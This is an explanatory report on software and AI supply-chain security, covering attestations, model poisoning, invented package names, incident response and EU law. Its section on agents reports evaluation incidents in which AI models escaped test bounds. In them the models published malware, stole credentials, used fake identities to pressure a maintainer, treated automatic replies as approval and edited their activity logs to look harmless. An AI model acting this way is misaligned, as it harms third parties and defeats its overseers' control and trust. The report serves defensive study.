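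Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) attributes the releases to an automated worm and says that an affected developer's device was involved but that Mistral's infrastructure was not affected. The npm packages were harmless in practice because a file they referred to was missing, although The Hacker News describes them as running the same malware as TanStack's, which the attacker may have intended. The Python package did work, downloading a credential stealer and running it in the background whenever a Linux program loaded the package. Microsoft's analysis, as reported by The Hacker News, found that the stealer avoided Russian-language systems and, on a machine that appeared to be in Israel or Iran, had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete everything.

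An attestation check could have been far more useful here than at TanStack. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) reports that Mistral's repository had no tag, commit or workflow run for version 2.4.6, and that the upload bypassed the normal release pipeline, so no genuine attestation could have tied the package to that pipeline. An installer that required one would have rejected the package, although such a rule is practical only if the supplier's genuine releases carry attestations too. Even without attestations, comparing the versions on PyPI with those in the repository would have flagged 2.4.6 as suspicious.

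The campaign also infected packages from the automation software company UiPath, the search project OpenSearch, and Guardrails AI, whose software filters what models produce. The Hacker News counted more than 170 infected packages and at least 400 GitHub repositories containing stolen credentials. OpenAI was among the companies that had to respond.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was another victim, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. Investigators from the security firm Mandiant searched its logs from 1 June and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users. Build records alone could not have shown whether anyone had, for the same reason that TanStack's did not reveal the original attack.

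### Policies that might have stopped it

Requiring an L3 builder would have been the most direct defense, because a platform that met L3 would have kept the poisoned cache from reaching the release workflow. A customer who accepted only L3 packages would also have been safe, but would have had to reject every genuine TanStack release with npm's L2 provenance. The rule therefore depends on the supplier moving to L3 first. To reach L3 on GitHub, developers currently call a shared workflow instead of writing their own. This leaves fewer places to attack, but SLSA cautions that customers then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

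Version 1.2 of SLSA added source attestations, which record who made a change to the code, whether anyone reviewed it and which protections were active. They would help if an attacker slipped malicious code into a project's main branch, as someone did to the programming language PHP. They would probably have made no difference at TanStack, because the attacker never merged anything and the release workflow's starting commit would have had a clean record.

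A much easier measure would have been an alert whenever a failed workflow run publishes a package. SLSA says this would have caught the TanStack releases within minutes. Standard verifiers do not check whether the run succeeded, so the project or its customers would have had to set up the alert themselves. The alert would not detect an attacker who let the tests pass.

An independent rebuilder is harder for an attacker to bypass. It builds the same source on its own machines and publishes the result in its own repository, so a poisoned cache at TanStack would not affect it. If the build gives identical results every time, customers can also compare the two versions, and any malicious addition will show up as a difference. But the extra builds cost money, and customers have to wait for them.

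The packages contained some clues that no provenance policy covers. The new dependency came from a GitHub commit instead of npm, and an installer that refused such dependencies would have kept the malware from starting as it did. According to OSV, the last good version of most affected packages dated from 15 March, so lock files made in the following eight weeks also protected their users.

These checks become burdensome for an application with thousands of dependencies. Under SLSA, a party that the customer trusts can examine a package's attestations and publish one signed result, called a verification summary. This saves the customer work, but any mistake by that party affects everyone who relies on it.

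### Why training is harder to attest

A developer can write an in-toto statement for a training run much as they would for a software build. The subject would be the hash of the weights, and the dependencies would include the dataset, the training code and any earlier model. However, a rebuilder could not check the statement by repeating the training run and comparing hashes.

The reason is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds away each 0.4 and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics processor does many additions at once and may finish them in a different order each time. Over millions of training steps, these differences grow into different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus say that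 drivers and other system software can alter the numbers too.

If a company loses the log of a reproducible software build, it can run the build again. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can reconstruct a training record this way, so the notes the training system kept at the time are the only authoritative account. If an attacker controlled that system, the system could have signed a valid attestation for a poisoned model, as TanStack's pipeline did for poisoned packages.

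A customer can download the source code of an open package and read the important parts, but a large model's training data may be secret and is in any case too big to read. Cesarano and Monperrus write that developers may keep it secret because licences forbid disclosure, because the training method is a trade secret, or because publishing the details could invite lawsuits. Even a developer who wants to be open may not know everything in the dataset, because a small change in the settings of the data-gathering software can alter what it collects.

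Models can also have several parents. A developer can average the weights of two models to make a third, or train a small model to imitate a larger one, so that the small model depends on both the larger model and the examples used. An investigator tracing a fault has to follow every branch. SLSA's build record has a list of dependencies, which could name two parent models as easily as two libraries, and L3 requires isolation, not repeatability. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore seem to overstate the problem when they argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent such models because they assume one parent and a repeatable process. Their criticism is fairer when applied to conventions, because developers have no common practice for what to record about a merge or a training run, or in how much detail.

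Cesarano and Monperrus also want records of the decisions around training. A developer may produce ten candidate models and release the one that passes its safety tests. Someone who quietly lowers the pass mark can change which model reaches customers without touching the data or the code, and an ordinary build record would not show this.

### What current proposals can verify, and the cost

The simplest proposal is to hash the dataset before training and put the hash in a signed statement with the hash of the finished weights. This takes little computing time. The largest model in the poisoning study described earlier trained on 260 billion tokens, or about a terabyte of text at four bytes per token. At 330 megabytes a second, the slowest hashing rate in the previous section, one processor would need about 53 minutes. An image collection can be hundreds of times larger, but many machines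 can share the work.

The hash lets a developer commit to a dataset without revealing it. In a later dispute, an investigator can check whether the data the developer hands over matches the data it originally recorded. If the developer also kept a hash of each document, it could quickly search for exact copies of a known poisoned document, though the search would miss a copy with even one character changed.

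But the hash does not prove that the training run used that dataset and nothing else, so the customer still has to trust the signer. Spoczynski and Melara write that current approaches lack an efficient way to cryptographically bind records of the training data to the resulting model.

Cesarano and Monperrus think it is most practical to verify the repeatable steps separately. An outsider with the inputs and settings could check data cleaning and file conversion in the same way as quantisation, with roughly the work of doing each step once more. Only training would then depend on an attestation. This would help, because an attacker could tamper with fewer steps undetected, but a poisoned document does its harm during training.

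An outsider could instead repeat the training and check whether the new model is statistically similar to the original. This takes as much compute as the original run, which rules it out for most large models. It is also a weak test for backdoors, because a model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger could look the same as a clean one on every statistic the outsider measures.

Repeating only parts of the run would be cheaper. Imagine that the developer saves its progress 1,000 times during training, and an outsider picks ten of the intervals at random, repeats them and looks for differences too large for rounding to explain. The extra computing is about 1% of the original run. If an attacker secretly altered the training in k of the 1,000 intervals, the chance of picking at least one of them is about

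1 − (1 − k/1000)¹⁰

which is 65% if k is 100, but only 1% if k is 1. Storage costs more than one might expect. A 13-billion-parameter model needs around 156 gigabytes per save, at 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and the running averages that training programs commonly keep, so 1,000 saves would take 156 terabytes. The outsider also needs the data, which the developer may not want to share. If the poisoned documents were in the declared dataset all along, repeating the training would reproduce the backdoor and find nothing wrong.

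A third approach uses processors that can run a program in an isolated area of memory and sign a statement of exactly what they loaded. If a whole training cluster could do this, a customer would need to trust only the chip maker and the code that ran, not the cluster's administrators. Intel already offers such isolation for ordinary processors but not yet for graphics processors. Cesarano and Monperrus consider the approach promising but say it does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. It also cannot detect poisoned data, because the hardware would record which dataset the system loaded, not whether that dataset was poisoned.

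Each change to a model needs a new record, so the work has to be repeated. Spoczynski and Melara say a typical deployment may have to verify dozens of model variants a day. At 330 megabytes a second, hashing three dozen variants of 100 gigabytes each would take about three hours.

### Which record can reveal which change

Several examples in the table come from the SLSA specification's threat list. In each case, somebody has to compare the record with what they expected.

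| Stage | Change | Record that can reveal it | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | An attacker adds code without review, as at PHP | Source attestation | Malicious code that a reviewer approved |
| Source | A website changes after a publisher lists it in a dataset | Hash of the original content | Poison that was there from the start |
| Build | An attacker builds from other source code, as with the browser extension The Great Suspender | Build provenance with an unexpected source | A wrong source that the customer's policy allows |
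| Build | Malicious code runs inside the genuine pipeline, as at TanStack | Comparison with an independent rebuild; sometimes the status of the run | Malicious code in the source, which the rebuild would include |
| Training | Someone swaps the dataset or base model for another | Training attestation with a hash of each input | Poison in the declared data, or a compromised training system |
| Training | Someone quantises a different model from the one they name | Record of the inputs and settings, which others can repeat | A backdoor in the original weights |
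| Distribution | An attacker uploads a package outside the pipeline, as with mistralai 2.4.6 | Missing or unexpected build provenance | Everything, if customers do not require provenance |
| Distribution | An attacker publishes under a similar name, as with an imitation of the package Browserify | Build provenance that names an unfamiliar repository | The deception, if the customer does not know the right repository |
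| Use | Someone replaces a model, adapter or document index in a running service | Log of the component versions behind each response | Changes to anything that the log leaves out |
| Use | A supplier announces that an installed component is bad | Bill of materials with hashes and parents | Components that nobody listed |

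## Compromised components introduced by AI agents

Programmers increasingly let coding agents choose packages and sometimes publish releases. A coding agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a programming task step by step. It can bring a compromised component into a supply chain by installing a bad package that someone else made, as a deceived programmer would, or by making and publishing one itself. Attackers have already exploited the first route. The documented cases of the second come from tests of AI models, though two of those tests reached real people and computers.

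### A malicious package in an AI-assisted commit

On 28 February 2026, a commit to openpaw-graveyard, a program that trades cryptocurrency on its own, added a dependency that could give thieves access to its users' wallets. The commit listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) traced the dependency to a campaign that Pezo's employer, the security firm ReversingLabs, calls PromptMink.

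The campaign used two layers of packages. First-layer packages offered cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code. Most of their many dependencies were popular and harmless, but a few were second-layer packages that stole data. One first-layer package, @solana-launchpad/sdk, brought the second-layer package @validate-sdk/v2 into openpaw-graveyard. The second package was presented as a tool for checking data but collected the files where developers keep passwords and keys. Its later versions also gave the attackers remote access to the machine.

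When npm removed an earlier second-layer package on 7 October 2025, the attackers republished the same code that day as @validate-sdk/v2 and pointed the first-layer packages to it. Those packages stayed online and kept their reputation. ReversingLabs found 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

Pezo suspects that the attackers wrote the packages' documentation to appeal to coding agents. An attacker can run a popular agent privately and keep revising the description until the agent picks the package, which is hard to do with human developers. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Pezo found two projects that had used the packages. He claims that the packages fooled agents more often than people, but gives no count of human victims. A co-author line shows that Claude helped with the commit, but a person may have asked for that package by name. ReversingLabs also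 sells scanning tools for this problem, and its attribution of the campaign to a North Korean group is its own inference.

A waiting period would not have helped, because @validate-sdk/v2 had been on npm for almost five months before the commit. A lock file would have recorded the malicious version like any other. But ReversingLabs had been detecting malicious versions since October, so checking every package in the dependency tree against its findings would probably have flagged the package.

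### Package names that models invent

Models also recommend packages that do not exist. Usually the installation fails, but if an attacker has noticed the invented name and registered it, the installer fetches the attacker's package. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

Some wrong names arise because a Python package and the module inside it can have different names. For example, programs load the image library Pillow as "PIL", so a model's install instructions may name "pil", a different package.

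*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) is the largest recent measurement. It repeated a study of 2024's models by Spracklen and colleagues, using the same programming questions. A smaller study, *Names Can Hurt* (2026), tested coding models that people run on their own computers. Its software flagged 21.7% of recommended package names as invented, but half of those exist on PyPI, so the table counts only the other half.

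| Models | Age | Share of recommended packages that did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial models, Spracklen and colleagues | Released mid-2023 to mid-2024 | 5.2% on average |
| Open models, Spracklen and colleagues | Released mid-2023 to mid-2024 | 21.7% on average |
| Five models, Churilov | Tested in April 2026 | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Local coding models, *Names Can Hurt* | Study published in August 2026 | About 11% |

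Churilov tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. He dates them all to between October 2025 and March 2026, but Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all five. The old questions may have been in the models' training data, which would make the rates look too low. He did not test agents that can look a package up before recommending it. Such an agent should avoid names that nobody has registered, but looking a name up does not help once an attacker has registered it.

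Attackers could target several companies' models at once, because all five models in the study invented the same 104 names, which account for about 42% of the invented recommendations. Of 2,282 invented names, only 25 (about 1%) were registered within roughly six months. One of the 25 had carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who registered them to protect people. He also found at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

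If 3.6% to 5.0% of recommendations are invented and 1% of invented names are registered within six months, about one recommendation in 2,000 to 2,800 would lead to a package that somebody registered after the model first invented its name. A company whose agents recommend 100 packages a day would encounter one every three or four weeks, though it might well be harmless. This rough estimate assumes that people register common and rare inventions at the same rate. Churilov's list of the 104 names was accidentally public for six months. He found no sign that this led to more registrations, but his sample was too small to detect anything except a large increase.

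### Agents that made the component themselves

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In one case, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real PyPI. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials stolen there to get further into its systems.

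Anthropic had asked the model to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. The prompt described the network as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, knew this. The model had been through Anthropic's usual safety training but ran without the misuse filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public models. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

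Anthropic first said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, but conceded that the model had gone to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior". In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment and announced an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the new assessment added a fourth incident and contradicted the July explanation.

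The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. Its August incident report covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

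This time the internet connection was deliberate. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. According to OpenAI, the instructions specified which networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI does not think the mistake fully explains what happened, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

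AISI then built a simulation to measure how often models behave like this, with other AI models simulating the outside world. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. "Completed" slightly overstates the result, because *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) counted every run in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to a maintainer's project, even if the simulated maintainer blocked it. But some runs ended before the model had got that far, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

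These percentages do not show how often GPT-6 Astra would attack in ordinary use. AISI wrote the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, described earlier attempts at the task as failures, and again switched off the classifiers. The model also sometimes suspected it was in a simulation and gave that as a reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues warn that this may have been an excuse rather than the real cause, and see a similar pattern in the incidents with Anthropic's models.

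OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This test also left out the production safeguards and gave models difficult or impossible tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for omitting conflicting independent findings. The two tests used different scenarios, so both results may be accurate. Buyers should not rely on either figure to predict how an agent will behave in their own systems, especially since newer versions appear quickly. By December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra on breaking into a network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

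Clearer instructions made attacks much less common. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked GPT-6 Astra, it attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

### Approval, publishing rights and logs

Four runs in 49 is still too many for a company to rely on instructions alone. If the chatbot company lets an agent maintain its software, it needs to control which packages the agent can add and what it can publish, and to keep a record of what the agent did.

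**New dependencies.** A person should approve any package the agent proposes before the agent installs it, because malicious code may run during installation, before anyone reviews the agent's finished work. The reviewer should follow a link to the package from the supplier's own website, which exposes most invented names, and check every other package that would be installed with it. In the PromptMink case, someone who read only the first-layer package would have found nothing malicious. The company can enforce the approval rule by letting the agent install only from an internal mirror of approved packages.

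The approval has to come from a person who has read the request. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The test software always sent the same automatic reply, an instruction to proceed using its best judgement. The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Many companies run agents with automatic replies like this one and should make sure the replies cannot count as approval.

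**Publishing rights.** An agent that fixes bugs does not need a token for PyPI or npm. It can prepare a release for a person to publish with a credential the agent cannot read. If the agent has to publish, its token should work for only one package and expire soon afterwards. These limits do not cover accounts the agent opens for itself, as agents did in both July incidents, so the company also has to restrict which websites the agent can reach and what it can do there. AISI now plans to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

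**Logs.** securityv0 (2026), a security website, suggests treating co-author lines as part of the audit trail and reviewing AI-assisted commits more strictly. This is a reasonable start, but a co-author line is ordinary text that anyone can add or leave out. A company gets better evidence by giving each agent its own account, because anything an agent does through an engineer's account is logged as the engineer's work. The log for each change should then record the agent and model version, who started the task, the instructions, any new packages, and who approved the result.

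The agent must not be able to edit the log. In AISI's incident, after someone challenged the agent, it changed its earlier public activity to make that activity look harmless. Someone must also watch the log while the agent is working. AISI's general security monitoring caught the problem on the fourth day, and AISI now plans to add monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

### Who is responsible for what an agent does

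Most of the relevant offences require that a person intended the harm or was reckless, which roughly means knowing of a serious risk and taking it without good reason. A court cannot convict a model, so a prosecutor would have to show what the people behind it knew: the developer that trained it, the operator that ran it and set its permissions, or the user who gave it the task. One company can have all three roles, as Anthropic did in its own tests.

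Some cases are fairly simple. Whoever ran PromptMink meant to steal, and whether an agent or a human chose the package should make little difference to their guilt. The developer who accepted the commit was a victim, but customers who lost money might accuse the developer of carelessness, which can lead to a civil claim even without a crime. Someone who tells an agent to publish malware is using the agent as a tool.

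Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody asked for the attack. Anthropic, as the operator, says in its defense that it did not know about the internet connection and had told the model there was none. If that is right, it is difficult to argue that Anthropic knowingly risked an attack on real systems. But Anthropic also says that checking the connection beforehand and watching the logs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, so a critic could argue that it was careless.

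AISI knew that its agents were online without classifiers, so its defence has to be that it did not foresee what they would do. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe, and admits it was too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved. A critic could reply that AISI had some warning, because OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, four days before the behaviour at AISI began.

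An operator's claim not to have known the risk will be a weaker defence from now on. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote after Anthropic's disclosure that two such reports do not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". An operator who gives a capable agent open internet access, switches off its safeguards and sets it an almost impossible task can find published accounts of what might happen. If the offence requires knowledge of the risk, a prosecutor would still need to show that the operator had it.

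Developers can argue that the operator removed their safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour seen in its tests. The counterargument is that the developer trained the model and usually knows most about how it behaves. A developer that finds a tendency like this and hides it from customers would be in a much worse position than one that publishes the result. Once the developer publishes, more of the responsibility plausibly moves to operators who ignore the warning.

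Automatic approval can make it unclear whether an operator or user authorised an agent's attack. Suppose an agent describes an attack, asks for permission, and gets a standard message telling it to continue. The operator arguably authorised the attack by setting up that reply. The operator could answer that nobody read the request, so nobody knew about the attack or intended it. That answer would be much less convincing if logs showed that the agent had made similar requests for weeks and that someone at the company had seen them.

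## Responding to a compromised component and reporting it

A company that finds malicious code in a component it has installed needs to work out where the code ran, stop it, and replace any credentials it may have stolen. Removing the component is only a small part of the response, because malware can steal credentials within minutes. The company may also have a legal duty to report the compromise, sometimes within 24 hours.

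### The steps in order

These steps are for a malicious software package. A suspect model needs a different response, described further on.

1. Find every system that used the component. The search should cover build logs, lock files, caches and containers, and must include indirect dependencies. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, describes an August attack on keyv, a caching library that very few victims had installed directly. The usual route was through eslint, a tool for checking code. Simply opening a copy of keyv's source folder could also start the malware, because the attacker had added startup instructions for a code editor and a coding agent.

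2. Disconnect those systems from the network, but leave them switched on. Disconnecting them stops the malware from sending out more data. Switching them off would erase their memory, which may contain evidence.

3. Preserve the evidence. Investigators need copies of the malicious files and the logs, with a hash of each. They have to work quickly, because part of the keyv malware deleted itself after about 24 hours, including the file that recorded when it had started.

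4. Replace the credentials. Someone first removes any program the malware left running, then uses a clean machine to revoke every credential it could have read. Publishing tokens come first, because they let a worm spread. In one attack, a thief with a single maintainer's account published 637 malicious versions of 317 packages in 22 minutes, according to The Hacker News. Issuing a new key without cancelling the old one is not enough, as LiteLLM learned in October.

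5. Rebuild from a clean base. Marinho advises rebuilding any machine on which the code definitely ran, because nobody can be sure that a list of known malicious files is complete. Mishcon de Reya recommends doing this before the machine regains access to sensitive credentials, as any remaining malware could steal the new ones too.

6. Revoke and reissue any signing certificates the attacker could have copied. Otherwise the attacker may be able to sign malware in the company's name long after everything else is fixed.

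7. Tell downstream users. They need to know the bad versions, when those were available, how to recognise an infection and which version is safe. The company should also check whether anyone has published packages from its accounts, because it would have to warn the users of those as well.

### Why revoking a token first can wipe a machine

Marinho writes that revoking stolen tokens immediately had been right in almost every supply-chain incident he had worked on. But doing so was dangerous with Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm behind the TanStack attack in May 2026. The worm left a small program on the victim's machine that used the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds for 24 hours. If GitHub rejected the token, the program deleted the user's home directory, the folder that holds their files. Akamai also reports this behaviour.

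The keyv malware had a similar trap, but the attacker could change the command remotely. Marinho points out that a victim therefore cannot know whether revoking the token will delete files, reinstall the malware or do nothing.

Disconnecting the machine makes the trap harmless while the machine is offline, because the program reacts only when GitHub rejects the token, and an offline machine gets no reply. The company can then revoke the token from elsewhere, as long as nobody reconnects the machine before removing the program or rebuilding it. But if a developer used the same token on two infected laptops and the company found and disconnected only one, revoking the token would wipe the other.

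Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how the software company dealt with this in May. Before changing any credentials, it messaged all its engineers to explain the trap and ask them not to revoke tokens or stop programs on their own machines. It then used its device-management software to scan every machine at once for files the worm leaves behind. This was safer than asking engineers to check for themselves, since some would have missed the message and others might have set off the trap. Infinum found no infected machines, so it never had to test the rest of its plan.

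Because an attacker can use a stolen token until somebody revokes it, a company shouldn't spend days on a perfect investigation while its publishing token still works. Disconnecting the machines known to be compromised takes minutes, so it makes sense to do that before revoking the token, even when there is no sign of a trap.

### Tokens that outlive the package

Uninstalling a malicious package does not cancel tokens that the malware has already obtained, and changing stored passwords may not either. A build machine can often use its own identity to get a temporary access token from a cloud service, and that token works until it expires. If malware obtains a one-hour token at 11:59 and the company deletes the package at noon, the attacker can still use the token until 12:59.

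After the agent-framework malware tried this, StepSecurity, quoted by Help Net Security, advised victims to disconnect affected machines before running Python or pip again. It also advised them to review which identities could request tokens and what those tokens allowed. Many cloud services check permissions on every request, so removing an identity's permissions can make its tokens useless before they expire. The company should also end active login sessions, because a stolen session may keep working after a password change.

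### OpenAI's two certificate rotations

In spring 2026, OpenAI had to replace the certificates for its desktop apps twice. The first compromise occurred on 31 March, when the automated workflow that signs its macOS apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news site Axios, reports that hackers had hijacked a developer's account to publish the malicious version.

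OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not steal the signing certificate, partly because of when it ran relative to when the workflow loaded the certificate. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. It blamed a misconfigured workflow, which fetched a third-party action (a reusable build step) by a changeable label instead of a fixed hash and had no waiting period for new packages.

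OpenAI then began adding waiting periods and other controls across the company, but had not finished when the TanStack attack happened in May. Malware ran on two employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. Those repositories contained signing certificates, which OpenAI replaced as a precaution.

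| | After Axios | After TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the malicious release | 31 March 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
| Certificates at risk | macOS | macOS, Windows, iOS and Android |
| OpenAI's announcement | 10 April | 13 May |
| Planned revocation of the old macOS certificate | 8 May | 12 June |
| ChatGPT desktop versions that could stop working | Before 1.2026.051 | 1.2026.118 and earlier |

Mac users had to update ChatGPT, Codex, Codex CLI and the Atlas browser by each deadline. Anyone who installed the first version with the new certificate in April had to update again by June. OpenAI told users to get updates only from the apps themselves or its official pages, since scammers could exploit a notice to reinstall. Windows and iOS users did not have to do anything.

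OpenAI told businesses that allow only approved apps to change their settings if they identified its apps by the certificate's fingerprint. Those that used its Apple team ID might not need to. Some users didn't know about the certificate change. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a user complains that macOS had moved Codex to the bin, and an Apple engineer replies with a link to the Axios notice.

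Both times, OpenAI waited about four weeks to revoke the old certificate. Revoking it immediately could have blocked new downloads and first launches of its genuine apps. Waiting was reasonably safe because Apple also notarises apps, meaning it checks each one and records its approval. OpenAI worked to block new approvals under the old certificate, so macOS would block a fake app by default, although a user could override the warning. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

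A developer that signs models with a long-lived key usually has no second check like Apple's. If someone may have stolen that key, the developer should tell users to stop trusting it at once, even if genuine models then fail the signature check until the developer signs them again.

### When a model or its training data is suspect

A backdoor in a model's weights acts only through the model's answers and tools. A company that suspects one in its chatbot should first disconnect the chatbot's tools or switch to another model. It needs to replace credentials only if the model could read them or the logs show suspicious tool calls. If the problem is code in a pickle file or a wrapper script, the company should treat it like a malicious package.

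The company should keep the suspect weights, the template, the settings and the chatbot's logs. An investigator will need the exact weights to look for the trigger, and retraining would not reproduce them. The company also has to find any models made from the suspect one, including quantised and merged versions and smaller models trained on its answers. Some of these may be clean, but the company would need to test them.

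The remedy depends on where the problem entered. If someone replaced the file on a hub, the company can restore a copy whose hash it recorded earlier. If some of the documents the chatbot searches are poisoned, deleting those and rebuilding the index is enough. If the company's own fine-tuning examples were poisoned, it can discard the fine-tuned model, remove the bad examples and fine-tune the clean base model again, which is usually affordable.

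Poison in the original training data is much harder to deal with. Developers save their progress during training, so they could go back to a point before training on any poisoned documents. But if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the data, the first will appear, on average, after about 0.4% of the run, so the developers would have to repeat nearly all the training.

Further training on clean data is cheaper, but some backdoors survive it. A developer that knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it and test the result, but the model may have a second trigger that nobody has found.

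Retraining is the only full remedy when the original data was poisoned, no clean version exists, and the model's use is too important to rely on tests alone. The developer first has to find and remove the poisoned documents, or the new model may learn the same backdoor. The chatbot company cannot retrain a model it did not make, so it would probably switch to another developer's.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

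The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for software and hardware products. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain events since 11 September 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act covers software only if it runs on the user's side, so it generally excludes services that people reach only remotely. The chatbot company would have no CRA duties for a chatbot on its website. If it offered the chatbot in a phone app, the Act would cover the app and any remote service the company had built to make the app work.

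From December 2027, Article 13(5) will require manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, expressly including free open-source ones, do not compromise a product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will have to fix it in its own product, tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has developed. It will also need a software bill of materials, which only has to list top-level dependencies. Such a list would have missed keyv in most affected products, so a careful manufacturer will list indirect dependencies too.

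The reporting duty already covers actively exploited vulnerabilities in the product and severe incidents. A severe incident includes anything that has put malicious code in the product or on its users' systems, or could do so. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of an attacker who compromises the channel for security updates. If the TanStack attack had happened in October 2026, OpenAI would arguably have had to report it, because someone with its signing certificates could have made malware look like a genuine OpenAI app.

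The deadlines for the early warning and the fuller notification run from when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that a reportable event has occurred. If that is 9:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, the early warning is due by 9:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday. If the manufacturer sends the fuller notification on Thursday 10 December, its final report on a severe incident is due by 10 January. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

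Manufacturers report through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a manufacturer must choose which national response team receives the report, usually the one in the country where it makes its security decisions. A manufacturer that chooses the wrong team may have to file again, so it is worth identifying the right one and registering in advance.

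The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the event and, where necessary, what they can do about it. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the reporting duty covers products sold before the Act applied, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them. Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that support open-source projects, will have to report from December 2027.

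### The AI Act and NIS2

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they work. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison the training data or pre-trained components used in training. A chatbot that answers questions about orders would not normally be high-risk.

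Article 15 was due to apply to most of these systems in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Under the CRA, a high-risk product that meets that law's security requirements can also count as meeting those in Article 15, but only if the manufacturer's declaration shows that the product provides the protection Article 15 requires.

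Article 55 of the AI Act covers the largest general-purpose models, which are classified as posing systemic risk. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure, so a developer that finds a backdoor before it causes harm may not have to report it under this article.

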